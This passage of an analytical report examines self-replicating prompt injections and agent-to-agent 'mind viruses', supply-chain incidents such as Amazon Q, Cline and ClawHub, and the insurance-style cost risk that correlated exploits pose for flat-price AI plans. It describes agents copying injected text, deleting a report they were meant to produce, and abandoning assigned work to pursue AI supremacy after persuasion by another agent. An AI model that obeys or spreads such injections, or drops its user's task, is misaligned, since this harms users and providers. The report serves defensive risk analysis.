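A short warning worked much better in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that gets the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They point out that in earlier attacks through shared memory, the surrounding software did the copying. In their experiments, an agent had to persuade other agents in ordinary conversation.

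Their main set-up was a team of six coding agents that took tasks from a shared list, worked on the same files and could message one another. The researchers put the idea into one agent's standing instructions and allowed that agent only to send messages. Because they planted the idea directly rather than by injection, the experiment tested only whether it could spread from that agent to the others. Each agent ran for 30 turns. Another model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning clear support for the idea, counted as an infection.

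The researchers used an automated search to find versions that spread well. Two of the four ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. Of the other two, one called for a single country to dominate and the other for AI to dominate humans.

The harmless ideas spread in all the models tested. The call for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be less susceptible to harmful ideas, though they note that the models differ in other ways too. Haiku 4.5 resisted despite being small and cheap, so developers' safety training may matter as much as capability.

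An instruction to waste tokens could fall on either side of that line. Unlike AI supremacy, it isn't obviously harmful, and the injections in *Beyond Max Tokens* looked like an ordinary tool that needed many steps. A model that refuses to join a campaign against humanity might still do some extra checking and tell other agents to do the same.

The team's layout had a large effect on infection rates. In one layout, the first agent could message all five others. High infection rates in this layout are weak evidence of self-replication, because the first agent could have persuaded everyone itself. In the other layout, the first agent could reach only one agent, which then had to persuade the remaining four. Infection rates were low, mostly because this second agent failed to persuade the others, although it succeeded in some trials. The versions of the idea had also evolved in the first layout,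 where an idea could spread widely even if the agents it persuaded were bad at persuading others. A search in the second layout might have found versions that spread further.

The researchers also studied chains of agents that met briefly, exchanged messages and then lost their context. An idea could persist only if an agent wrote it into a file that it would read later. Across the study, agents with no task or identity were more susceptible than agents that already had a task. This is reassuring for most customers, whose agents usually have a task, but less so for users of personal assistants that wait in a chat all day.

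A brief warning in agents' standing instructions about self-spreading ideas, or "mind viruses", made the agents almost immune to them. In *AgentWorm*, the strongest warning still left the attack with a 37% success rate. The difference probably comes from how the two attacks work. A mind virus arrives as a message from another agent, which a warned agent can dismiss, while the AgentWorm text ends up among the agent's own instructions, next to the warning. The two experiments also used different models. A provider could add a warning to every agent it runs for very little money, but it shouldn't expect the same result against text that has already reached the instruction files.

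Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". The ideas took some effort to develop, and a version that worked on one model or set-up often failed on another.

### What OpenAI found in training

OpenAI's own models can also copy hostile text. *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, which the company published on 25 September 2026, reports a finding from June, when it was training GPT-5.6. The finding came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to attack its other models automatically. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the target's response and tries again, and OpenAI uses the results to train its products.

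According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press, OpenAI had given the attacker the extra goal of getting the target to repeat the injection where others could see it, so the models didn't start copying text spontaneously. The tests used simulated training tasks, many involving connected services such as email and calendars.

OpenAI described three examples. In an email task, the agent copied the hostile text into its reply. In a file task, it deleted the report it was supposed to produce and saved a copy of the attack in a file. In the third, a series of messages on the workplace chat service Slack gradually drew the agent away from its user's request until it forwarded the hostile text. The target was GPT-5.4-mini in the first two cases and the larger GPT-5.5 in the third.

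In the Slack example, which OpenAI calls "multi-hop", the hops are pieces of text that one agent read in turn, not separate agents. All three examples end after one agent copies the text. A second agent would presumably be vulnerable if it ran the same model with similar tools, but OpenAI's examples don't test that, so they give no reproduction number. They do show that current agents doing everyday office tasks can read hostile text and copy it to where others will read it.

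*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. The company published the finding because it considered the type of attack new, not because of an incident, according to *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. The basic idea of self-replicating prompt injections goes back at least to Morris II. The newer part is that an automated attacker found working examples against recent models during routine training.

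OpenAI now includes self-replication among GPT-Red's goals when training future models, which exposes those models to such attacks before release. OpenAI expects this to make them more resistant. Outside commentators whom Cross cites also advise companies to limit which agents have tools to write and send content. These limits would work even when a model's training fails, because an agent without those tools can't pass an injection on.

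OpenAI's newer models resist most injections. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against indirect injections, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the other 2.87% of attempts succeeded and every successful injection also copied itself, an infected agent would have to expose about 35 others to infect one, on average.

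That calculation is probably too optimistic, because the score is an average over many different attacks. If 3 attacks in 100 work, an attacker can find those three and discard the rest, and an attack that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on the next. An injection's reproduction number depends on its own success rate, which could be near zero for most injections and very high for a few.

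### How fast, and at what cost?

*AgentWorm* comes closest to measuring speed, but it counts in interaction cycles and doesn't say how long a cycle lasts. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that a network of agents running MiniMax would be almost fully infected after about five cycles, and in another after seven or eight. The second estimate fits their figures better. If the number of infected agents multiplies by 5.2 each cycle, one infected agent leads to about 3,800 after five cycles, far short of 40,000.

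In one of the paper's examples that includes clock times, an infected agent greeted a new arrival in a group chat. Just under two minutes later, the new arrival was infected and trying to recruit a third agent. If every cycle took two minutes, eight cycles would take about 16 minutes. But the timing depended on a third agent joining the chat at the right moment. If an agent met five new agents a day, eight cycles would take eight days, which would give defenders far more time to react.

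*Mind Viruses* fixed each agent's run at 30 turns, so it shows how far an idea spread in those turns but not how many hours that would take in a real team. OpenAI's examples stop at the first copy, so they don't measure speed either.

One of the three harmful instructions in *AgentWorm* aimed to waste resources, including tokens. It succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 69% for one that collected information about the computer and 57% for one that took further orders from the attacker. With 750 trials for each instruction, the gap between 69% and 57% is too large to be chance, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that only the route matters, not the type of instruction. With the model GLM-5 and direct messages, success ranged from 16% to 62% depending on the instruction. An attacker who wanted to raise costs therefore couldn't assume that a text written to do so would spread as well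 as one written for another purpose.

The researchers checked only whether the wasteful instruction had run and didn't count the tokens it used. So none of these experiments measured a rise in cost from an injection that copied itself between agents. The task multipliers in the previous section came from injections that didn't spread. An injection that also has to spread might need to use fewer resources, since an agent that is stuck in a loop or out of budget can't pass it on.

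Copying the injection to another agent also uses tokens. In *AgentWorm*, an infected agent could exchange several messages with its target before the target accepted the text, and more if the target refused at first. These messages add to the cost of running both agents.

The coding teams in *Mind Viruses* also wasted effort by pursuing unrelated goals. In one run, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 spent their time discussing whales and set up a project to preserve whale sounds. In another, agents abandoned their assigned work to pursue AI supremacy. Because each agent was limited to 30 turns, this activity mostly replaced the assigned work. If a product kept the agents running until they finished the original task, someone would have to pay for both the unrelated activity and the task.

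## How quickly have real exploits reached many users?

Real exploits have reached the most users through channels those users already shared, such as a software release or a registry of skills. One unauthorised release of a coding assistant had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. There is much less public evidence of exploits being copied from agent to agent. In the closest case, some agents on a social network for AI agents reposted versions of text that researchers had planted.

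The two routes work at different speeds because a self-copying injection has to compromise one agent after another, while someone who tampers with a shared component needs to succeed only once. But a shared component usually has an owner who can withdraw it.

### Two tampered releases

In July 2025, Amazon unknowingly shipped a hostile prompt in its Amazon Q extension, which adds an AI coding assistant to the editor Visual Studio Code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) relays the account of someone who claimed responsibility. This person proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July, obtained administrator credentials and got the prompt into version 1.84.0, released on 17 July. The added code called Amazon's own agent and asked it to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension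 Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025).

Nothing was wiped. A syntax error stopped the code from running, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), dated 23 July, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS revoked the access token that had let the attacker in, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean 1.85.0. The bad version was already gone when JFrog wrote about it on 23 July, so it was available for six days at most.

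SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installs is the extension's total since its launch, and AWS gave no figure for version 1.84.0. AWS asked everyone who had that version to update, because withdrawing a release doesn't remove it from computers that already have it. The attacker's own mistake prevented the damage, so the case is better evidence of how widely a hostile prompt can be distributed than of how well the defences worked.

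Prompt injection played a part in a similar break-in at Cline, which makes another coding assistant. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the company set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports on its public GitHub page. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so instructions planted in a report could take over the agent and, through it, expose the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

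Security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm credential. npm is a public registry from which programmers install software packages.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Its only change was to also install OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the earlier experiments. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., just under eight hours later. It marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, according to the advisory text on the security company Miggo's site.

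Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of people may be lower, because automated systems download packages too. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations the same day. Cline found no stolen data and reported no effect on users other than the unwanted installation.

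The injection flaw affected only one agent, Cline's. Users received an ordinary software package with an extra installation step, and their own agents didn't have to read or follow any injected instructions. An attacker who takes over one well-placed agent can therefore reach thousands of people without spreading the injection to other agents.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the first wave of malicious skills to 27–29 January 2026 and a much larger one to 31 January–2 February. It counted 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on the registry and judged 341 (12%) malicious. It attributed 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers needed only one file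 and an account more than a week old to publish a skill, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

Counts of malicious skills differ. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites another team's total of at least 1,184 by 5 February, from twelve accounts, while Koi had found only 824 by 16 February. The teams probably used different criteria. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, flagged hundreds of skills in early February, but many of those were insecure rather than hostile. By all these counts, a handful of publishers seem to have uploaded most of the malicious skills.

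Most of these skills spread ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 of them and found that 86% told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. In the ClawHavoc campaign, the prerequisite was a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The episode shows how fast attackers can fill a new registry with malicious skills, but it is weaker evidence of how readily agents follow malicious instructions.

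How many people the skills reached is unclear. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) reports that one had 7,743 downloads when a researcher found it on 2 February. But *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that the attackers inflated their download counts to rank above genuine skills. A download also doesn't prove that anyone installed the fake prerequisite. Koi and OpenSourceMalware describe what the malware could steal, but neither gives the number of victims.

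ClawHub removed the skill with 7,743 downloads the next day, but other removals took longer. On 3 February, OpenSourceMalware complained that most of the skills it had reported were still in OpenClaw's public code repository. OpenClaw had begun scanning skills with VirusTotal by 9 February, according to Underhill (2026) in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. The system blocks skills that look malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rechecks every active skill daily. OpenClaw admitted that the scanning would miss some skills that use plain language to tell an agent to do harm. These could easily include skills that waste tokens, which may contain no malware.

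Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the scanners had failed to block between February and May. Researchers had publicly exposed one in March, and people could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

One of the five skills was disguised as a financial adviser. Each time an agent used it, the skill fetched a list of product links from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change what every installed copy recommended without issuing an update. A skill like this might take weeks to reach many users and then change its behaviour for all of them in one day. A provider that watched only for sudden jumps in downloads would miss the change.

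Later figures suggest that the cleanup was thorough but slow. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub on 20 April, just under 1%. By 15 July, only 23 of them were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious. The scanners remain unreliable, though. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all of them had checked. The same study found that the top 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads, so a malicious skill's reach depends heavily on whether it gets into that group.

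| Incident | Time available | Known reach | Confirmed harm | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | 6 days at most | No figure for this version | None | Withdrawal and a clean release |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | Unwanted installation of OpenClaw | Deprecation and a clean release |
| ClawHub skills | Days to months | 7,743 downloads for one skill, possibly inflated | Malware on offer, but no count of victims | Deletions, bans and scanning |

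None of these attacks was meant to waste tokens. They show how many users a bad component can reach before its owner reacts, but a provider would need other evidence to estimate the cost.

### Worms that steal credentials

The self-copying worms that hit npm in 2025 and 2026, of which Shai-Hulud is the best known, spread through stolen credentials rather than prompt injection. An infected package searches the programmer's computer for publishing credentials, and the worm uses them to release infected versions of that programmer's own packages. When other programmers install those, the worm does the same on their computers. In February 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a similar worm that targeted developers through npm and AI tools.

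The Cline release used one stolen credential and drew about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, which gives a rough idea of how fast one round of such a worm could be. If 1 in 1,000 of those downloads had exposed the credentials for an equally popular package, the next round would have had four infected releases and about 16,000 downloads, and both rounds could have fit into one day.

A prompt injection would probably spread less reliably than a worm that uses stolen credentials, because each new model it reaches has to follow the injected text, whereas a stolen credential works until someone revokes it. But an injection could reach more people, since credential worms need victims who publish software, and far more people have an assistant that can send email.

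### Injections on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for phrases typical of injections (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They reviewed the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The true number is presumably higher, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording.

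Site operators had planted 81% of these injections themselves, commonly to protect content from AI systems, detect bots or improve a site's reputation. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time, whereas in a fast outbreak most injections would have been new. Injections were less common on the most popular sites than on obscure ones, so the pages that most agents visit were less likely to contain one.

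Some of this text would waste tokens if a model obeyed it. In a slightly larger collection of 15,387 injections, 29% asked for either random numbers or endless repetition of a fixed phrase. The operators may have wanted to spoil the model's answer more than to run up anyone's bill. Limits on response length would also cap the cost of each reply.

Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, attempts at self-promotion and requests for AI readers to stay away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that streams text forever, perhaps to waste their resources. Injections in Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts.

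These searches measure the text that agents might encounter, but models rarely follow it. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for closed commercial models and 4.2% for small open ones. For the small models it reached 8% when the page arrived as plain text, probably because removing the formatting also removes signs that the instruction was hidden. The test involved only summaries, so an agent with tools might behave differently.

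Careful targeting can make a malicious page more effective. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. The attackers had raised their pages' search rankings so that more agents would find them. One page, disguised as software documentation, told coding agents to buy a $3 licence. When Zscaler tested its own agent on this page with 26 different models, 4 of them made the payment. The article doesn't report any payments by real customers' agents.

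### A social network for agents

Moltbook is a discussion site, opened in January 2026, where AI agents post and reply to one another. Many of these agents run on OpenClaw. In principle, an injection could spread easily there.

Estimates of how much hostile text Moltbook contains depend on how "hostile" is defined. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classed 3,378 of 228,684 posts (1.5%) as explicitly malicious, including scams and attempts to steal credentials. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found adversarial content in 12.8% of 370,737 posts. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reported the highest figure, 18.4% of 39,026 posts, but it counted any language that might prompt another agent to act, which can be harmless.

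On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to the same person published 1,884 posts with an injection meant to get upvotes and follows from agents, including more than 1,000 in a single minute. 10a Labs didn't measure whether any agents complied. In separate attacks, someone tried to get agents to transfer cryptocurrency, but Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* couldn't confirm that any attempt worked. It notes that some agents posted warnings to the others.

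For *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, researchers at the security company Zenity Labs published posts on Moltbook that encouraged agents to follow a harmless link, then counted the visits to measure whether agents obeyed. In less than a week, they recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Simple injections had mostly failed in their laboratory tests, so they made the successful posts read more like ordinary contributions.

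Following a link asks little of an agent, and many agents that did so would presumably have refused to do something harmful. The result could still matter for providers' costs, because requests for needless work can also look harmless. Each post stayed near the top of the feed for only five to ten minutes, so the researchers had to keep posting from several accounts. The 1,000 addresses therefore reflect sustained human effort, and reaching one agent didn't automatically lead to reaching another.

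Some agents published their own variations of the posts. This is the closest these studies come to showing self-replication outside the laboratory, but Zenity Labs gave only a few examples and didn't measure whether the copies brought in more visitors. Some agents may also have posted copies because their owners told them to. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) estimated that more than half of the active accounts showed signs of human influence.

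### The warning of an email worm

The security writer Daniel Miessler expects a much larger attack. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (18 August 2026), he argues that attackers have been collecting email addresses and other ways to reach people's AI systems, and are waiting until enough people let AI read their messages. They would then send injections that steal data and forward themselves to each victim's contacts. He thinks this becomes very likely in late 2026 or early 2027, when he also expects openly available models to match the leading ones from earlier in 2026. Attackers could use the open models without a provider's restrictions.

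None of the Amazon Q, Cline or ClawHub incidents spread from agent to agent. When OpenAI described self-replicating injections in September, a month after Miessler's post, it had seen them only in simulated tasks. The evidence here includes no confirmed large outbreak, but this is only weak evidence against Miessler's forecast, because he predicts a quiet period while attackers wait. The forecast will be easier to judge after early 2027.

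Miessler's argument has some support from ClawHub, where attackers arrived within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. This fits the idea that attackers follow users to new products. The evidence against his argument is that assistants rarely follow injected instructions on the open web, although a serious attacker would use something better than the typical web injection. Miessler also gives no figures for how many assistants can both read a stranger's email and send messages without asking their owner. That number matters because a person can stop the worm if the assistant has to ask first.

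An email worm would also be harder to remove. Amazon, Cline and ClawHub each controlled the place where users got the bad software. But copies of a hostile email would be in thousands of inboxes across many companies, and each email service or assistant maker would have to block them separately.

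## Why would one exploit upset the costs of a whole customer base?

A provider that charges flat prices can tolerate some runaway agents every month because most other customers' agents behave normally. An email worm or a bad update to a popular skill could raise the cost of serving many customers in the same week. The extra cost per customer might be modest, but it would add up, with fewer normal customers to offset it.

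### Why flat prices usually work

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a survey of AI price lists, found that plans offering unmetered use at a fixed price per user are now rare among companies built around AI but standard at established software firms. Microsoft, for instance, includes 365 Copilot in plans that cost $18 to $32 per user per month.

Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, argues that anyone who sells AI use at a fixed price is in the same position as an insurer. Light users' payments cover heavy users' costs, and the seller makes money as long as total costs stay below its income. As an example of a heavy user, Gomes cites a subscriber to one of Anthropic's Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, who did about $1,800 worth of work at list prices in two days. The figure is known because a wrong setting sent the work through a metered account.

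To see why a provider can afford such customers, suppose it has a million customers who each pay $20 a month. Serving each one costs $10 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $30 (a measure of how far individual costs typically lie from the average). The standard deviation is larger than the average because most people use little and a few use a lot. Each month, the provider takes in $20 million and expects to spend $10 million serving them, which leaves an expected margin of $10 million.

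If customers' costs are independent, one customer's expensive month doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The highs and lows then largely cancel out, so the total has a standard deviation of only $30,000, or 0.3%. In about two months out of three, the provider would spend between $9.97 million and $10.03 million.

Gomes's simulations show the same effect on a smaller scale. With 10,000 customers who cost $30 each on average, the total was $309,000 or less in 99% of runs, 3% above the expected $300,000. When 5% of the customers were much heavier users than the rest, that figure rose only to $318,000. Gomes attributes much of this stability to the plan's usage cap, but the simulations also assume that customers' costs are independent, which would no longer be true if one exploit affected many customers.

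### What a small correlation does

The variance of the total cost, which is its standard deviation squared, is

*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*²

*N* is the number of customers and *σ* is the standard deviation of one customer's monthly cost. *ρ* is the average correlation between two customers' costs, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. The left-hand term comes from the variation in each customer's own cost, and the right-hand term from pairs of customers. A million customers form almost a trillion pairs, counting each pair in both directions.

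With so many pairs, a correlation *ρ* of only 0.001 raises the standard deviation of the total from $30,000 to about $949,000. An analyst comparing any two customers' bills would never notice a correlation that small.

Growth doesn't solve the problem. The table shows the standard deviation as a percentage of the average total for providers of different sizes.

| Customers | Independent costs | Correlation of 0.001 |
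|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 9.9% |
| 1 million | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 0.03% | 9.5% |

Actuaries, who do the mathematics of insurance, use the term "common shock" for an event that raises many customers' costs at the same time. *Auto-balanced common shock claim models* traces the idea's use in insurance to a 2003 paper by Lindskog and McNeil, who took it from engineering research on reliability.

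In *The Common Shock Model for Correlated Insurance Losses*, Meyers derives a floor like the one in the right-hand column. As an insurer grows, its losses become more predictable relative to their size, but only up to a point. The model fits results from 55 commercial vehicle insurers fairly well, although Meyers chose some of its settings by judgement. He also writes that actuaries who assume independence have almost always underestimated how much losses vary.

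Pooling customers still helps when they share some shocks, because the cost swings particular to each one cancel out. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) shows that sharing losses can make members of a pool less likely to run out of money, even if some events hit all of them to different degrees.

The standard deviation doesn't show whether the variation comes from many small changes or a few large ones. A figure of $949,000 could mean that the total constantly drifts up and down by about 9%, or that it is normal in 99 months out of 100 and $9.5 million higher in the other. The rare event would cost an average of only about 10 cents per customer per month, which is easy to add to the price, but the bill would use up nearly a whole month's margin when it arrived. Meyers considers gradual changes, such as inflation and trends in court rulings, and sets aside natural catastrophes,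 which a fast-spreading exploit would resemble more closely.

### From one task to one customer's bill

The size of the shock depends on how much an exploit raises a customer's total cost. Suppose a customer normally costs *C* dollars a month to serve, and a share *s* of that comes from tasks that run into the exploit. If the task multiplier is *m*, those tasks now cost *msC* instead of *sC*. The rest still cost (1 − *s*)*C*. Adding the two parts and dividing by *C* gives the user multiplier:

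1 + *s*(*m* − 1)

If affected tasks normally account for 60% of a customer's cost, and each now costs 16 times as much as usual, the customer's total cost is multiplied by 1 + 0.6 × 15 = 10. A multiplier of 16 for each task is near the top of the range that researchers usually measured when agents still finished their work. The 60% figure is hypothetical and high. If affected tasks normally accounted for only 5% of the cost, the same exploit would multiply the customer's total by 1.75.

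The share *s* is a share of cost, not of the number of tasks. If an agent encounters the exploit in one task out of ten, but that task is its long weekly research job, *s* could be more than half.

Even the 658-fold increase that Zhou and colleagues measured would do limited damage if it affected only cheap requests. If those requests made up 0.1% of a customer's cost, and the multiplier applied to their full cost, not just to output, the customer's total would rise by about two-thirds.

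When an exploit hits a mix of cheap and expensive tasks, *m* should be the factor by which their total cost rises, not the average of their task multipliers. In Zheng and Chen's tests with GPT-5.5, total cost rose by a factor of 3.5, while the task multipliers averaged 6.0. With *s* at 0.6, the user multiplier would be 2.5 using the total and 4.0 using the average.

The formula also assumes that the customer starts the same number of tasks as usual. The multiplier would be higher if people retried failed tasks and lower if they gave up on a slow agent.

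### From one customer to a million

Each of the illustrative provider's customers normally costs it a third of a dollar a day, so an exploit that multiplied that cost by ten would add $3 a day per affected customer. If it affected 2% of customers for 3 days, the provider would pay an extra $180,000, less than 2% of its monthly margin. If it affected 20% of customers for 10 days, the extra cost would be $6 million, or 60% of the margin. At that rate, the extra cost would equal the whole month's margin in about 17 days.

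For any exploit of this kind, the extra cost is

*N* × *a* × *c* × *s*(*m* − 1) × *d*/30

where *a* is the affected share of customers, *c* is what an affected customer normally costs per month, and *d* is the number of days the exploit lasts. Because the inputs are multiplied together, halving the affected share saves as much as halving the number of days. What matters is how far each one could plausibly move. The table starts from the $6 million case and lowers one input at a time.

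| Input | In the $6 million case | Lower value | Extra cost after this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 20% | 2% | $600,000 |
| Share of cost from affected tasks | 60% | 5% | $500,000 |
| Task multiplier | 16 | 1.8 | $320,000 |
| Containment time | 10 days | 8 hours | $200,000 |

There is some public evidence for two of these inputs. Experiments have measured task multipliers, and the tampered Cline release lasted about eight hours, while some malicious skills stayed up for months. There are no public estimates of the affected share for an exploit that raises costs, or of how much of a customer's cost would come from affected tasks, and download counts can't supply either figure. Together, the two missing inputs could change the answer by a factor of more than 100.

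The added cost also depends on which customers are affected. People who install many skills and run agents all day are more likely to meet an exploit, and they already cost more to serve. If the 2% of affected customers normally cost $50 a month rather than $10, three days of tenfold use would add $900,000 instead of $180,000.

A usage cap would limit how much any one customer could add to the provider's costs, but caps on expensive plans can be high. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in June 2026 that a customer who used all of a $200 ChatGPT plan could cost OpenAI up to $14,000 (TechSpot, *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*, 2026).

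Cost estimates based on list prices are probably too high for a company that runs its own models. Gomes points out that the true cost of producing a token is private and lower than the price, so outsiders can calculate only an upper bound. In one of Gomes's simulations of a web-hosting plan, 10,000 light users brought in $87,000 more than they cost if the seller's costs were a quarter of list price, but lost the seller $251,000 at full list price. If the illustrative provider's $10 per customer were based on list prices and its own costs were a quarter of that, the $6 million shock would cost it $1.5 million.

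A provider can't expect to find the danger in its own records, either. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) gives a formula for shocks that hit each party only with some probability. The covariance between two parties' event counts is the rate of shocks multiplied by each party's chance of being hit. If the $6 million exploit has a 1% chance of happening each month and hits 20% of customers, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004. This is also roughly the correlation between two customers' costs, because an affected customer costs an extra $30, which in this example equals the standard deviation of a customer's costs. The provider's data from before the first such exploit would include none of this added correlation.

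Doubling the chance of an exploit doubles that correlation, while doubling the share of customers it affects quadruples it. Attacks that reach many customers therefore make the total cost far harder to predict than a larger number of small attacks would.

### When the servers are full

The costs described so far are those of a reseller, whose bill grows with every extra token. A provider that runs its own models may have paid for its computing capacity long before. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to huge cloud contracts while its customers remain free to leave. When such a provider has idle machines, an exploit mostly uses those, and the extra cash cost may be little more than electricity, but once the machines are full, customers have to wait.

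In the example, a tenfold rise in use by 2% of customers increases total use by 18%, and the same rise by 20% of customers increases it by 180%. If the provider normally uses 80% of its capacity, the 18% increase raises that to 94%. In the simplest model of a queue, the average response time is proportional to 1/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the fraction of capacity in use, so responses would take about three and a half times as long. Real providers spread work over many machines and process requests in batches, which should soften the effect, but delays still grow quickly as spare capacity runs out.

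The larger exploit would require more than twice the provider's total capacity, so the provider wouldn't pay the full $6 million. Over 10 days, its servers could produce at most 25% more than their normal output, and that extra output is worth about $830,000 in this example. Demand beyond that would cause longer queues, failed requests and tighter limits, unless the provider quickly rented more machines.

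Those delays would affect customers whose agents never encountered the exploit. They would also affect customers on metered plans whose work ran on the same machines, so the provider could lose revenue from the part of its business that seemed safe. Ordinary growth can have similar effects. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported in April that surging demand was straining Anthropic's capacity and that users were facing tighter limits and periodic outages.

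### How far insurance is a guide

Insurers call it "accumulation" when many policyholders make claims within a short period. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) models the cost of such an episode as proportional to the number of policyholders, so growth doesn't reduce an insurer's cost per policyholder. Policyholders at risk from the same storm live near each other, so an insurer can avoid covering too many houses in one area. In cyber insurance, policyholders may instead be linked by software they all use, and mapping all the links may be hopeless, according to the same study.

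Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, deal with this by calculating losses separately for ordinary times and for a crisis. In ordinary times, cloud outages affect policyholders more or less independently, so averaging works. In a crisis, one cloud company fails and all its users lose service for the same length of time. Each policyholder's loss then depends on how long the outage lasts, how large the business is and how much of its work relies on that cloud. These three factors correspond closely to the number of days, the customer's normal cost and the share *s* in the formula for an exploit.

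Lopez and Nkameni ask whether the insurer would survive the crisis. They don't estimate its probability, because they consider that impossible to do accurately for events that haven't happened yet. They assume that individual claims are moderate and that the main danger is the number of victims. That assumption fits wasted tokens well, since the $6 million case involves only $30 per affected customer.

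Their model also includes a recovery period in which losses shrink gradually after service returns. The extra use caused by an exploit could fade gradually too, if some agents still had the hostile text in their files. If the extra use in the $6 million case took another six days to fall evenly to zero, it would add $1.8 million to the cost.

An insurer can spread its risk by seeking out policyholders who use different cloud companies. An AI provider would find this hard to copy because its customers all use its own small set of models, which puts it in a similar position to an insurer whose policyholders all rely on the same cloud.

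An exploit could also raise the frequency and severity of losses together. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) notes that classical insurance models treat the two as unrelated, although they may be related in cyber risk. The earlier example had 2 runaway agents per 100 customers at $50 each, an average of $1 per customer. If an exploit raised those figures to 60 agents at $100 each, the average would be $60 per customer.

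Providers would probably struggle to insure against this risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public descriptions of what each covers. It finds that policies mostly neither promise nor exclude cover for attacks that run up a victim's computing costs. It finds no product that covers losses accumulating across many insured companies when a shared model fails.

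Leung and colleagues rate losses from cost attacks as independent. That is reasonable when an attacker targets one company at a time, but an exploit that spreads through a shared skill would combine the cost attack with the accumulation problem, which they treat separately. They also had no data on the frequency or size of claims.

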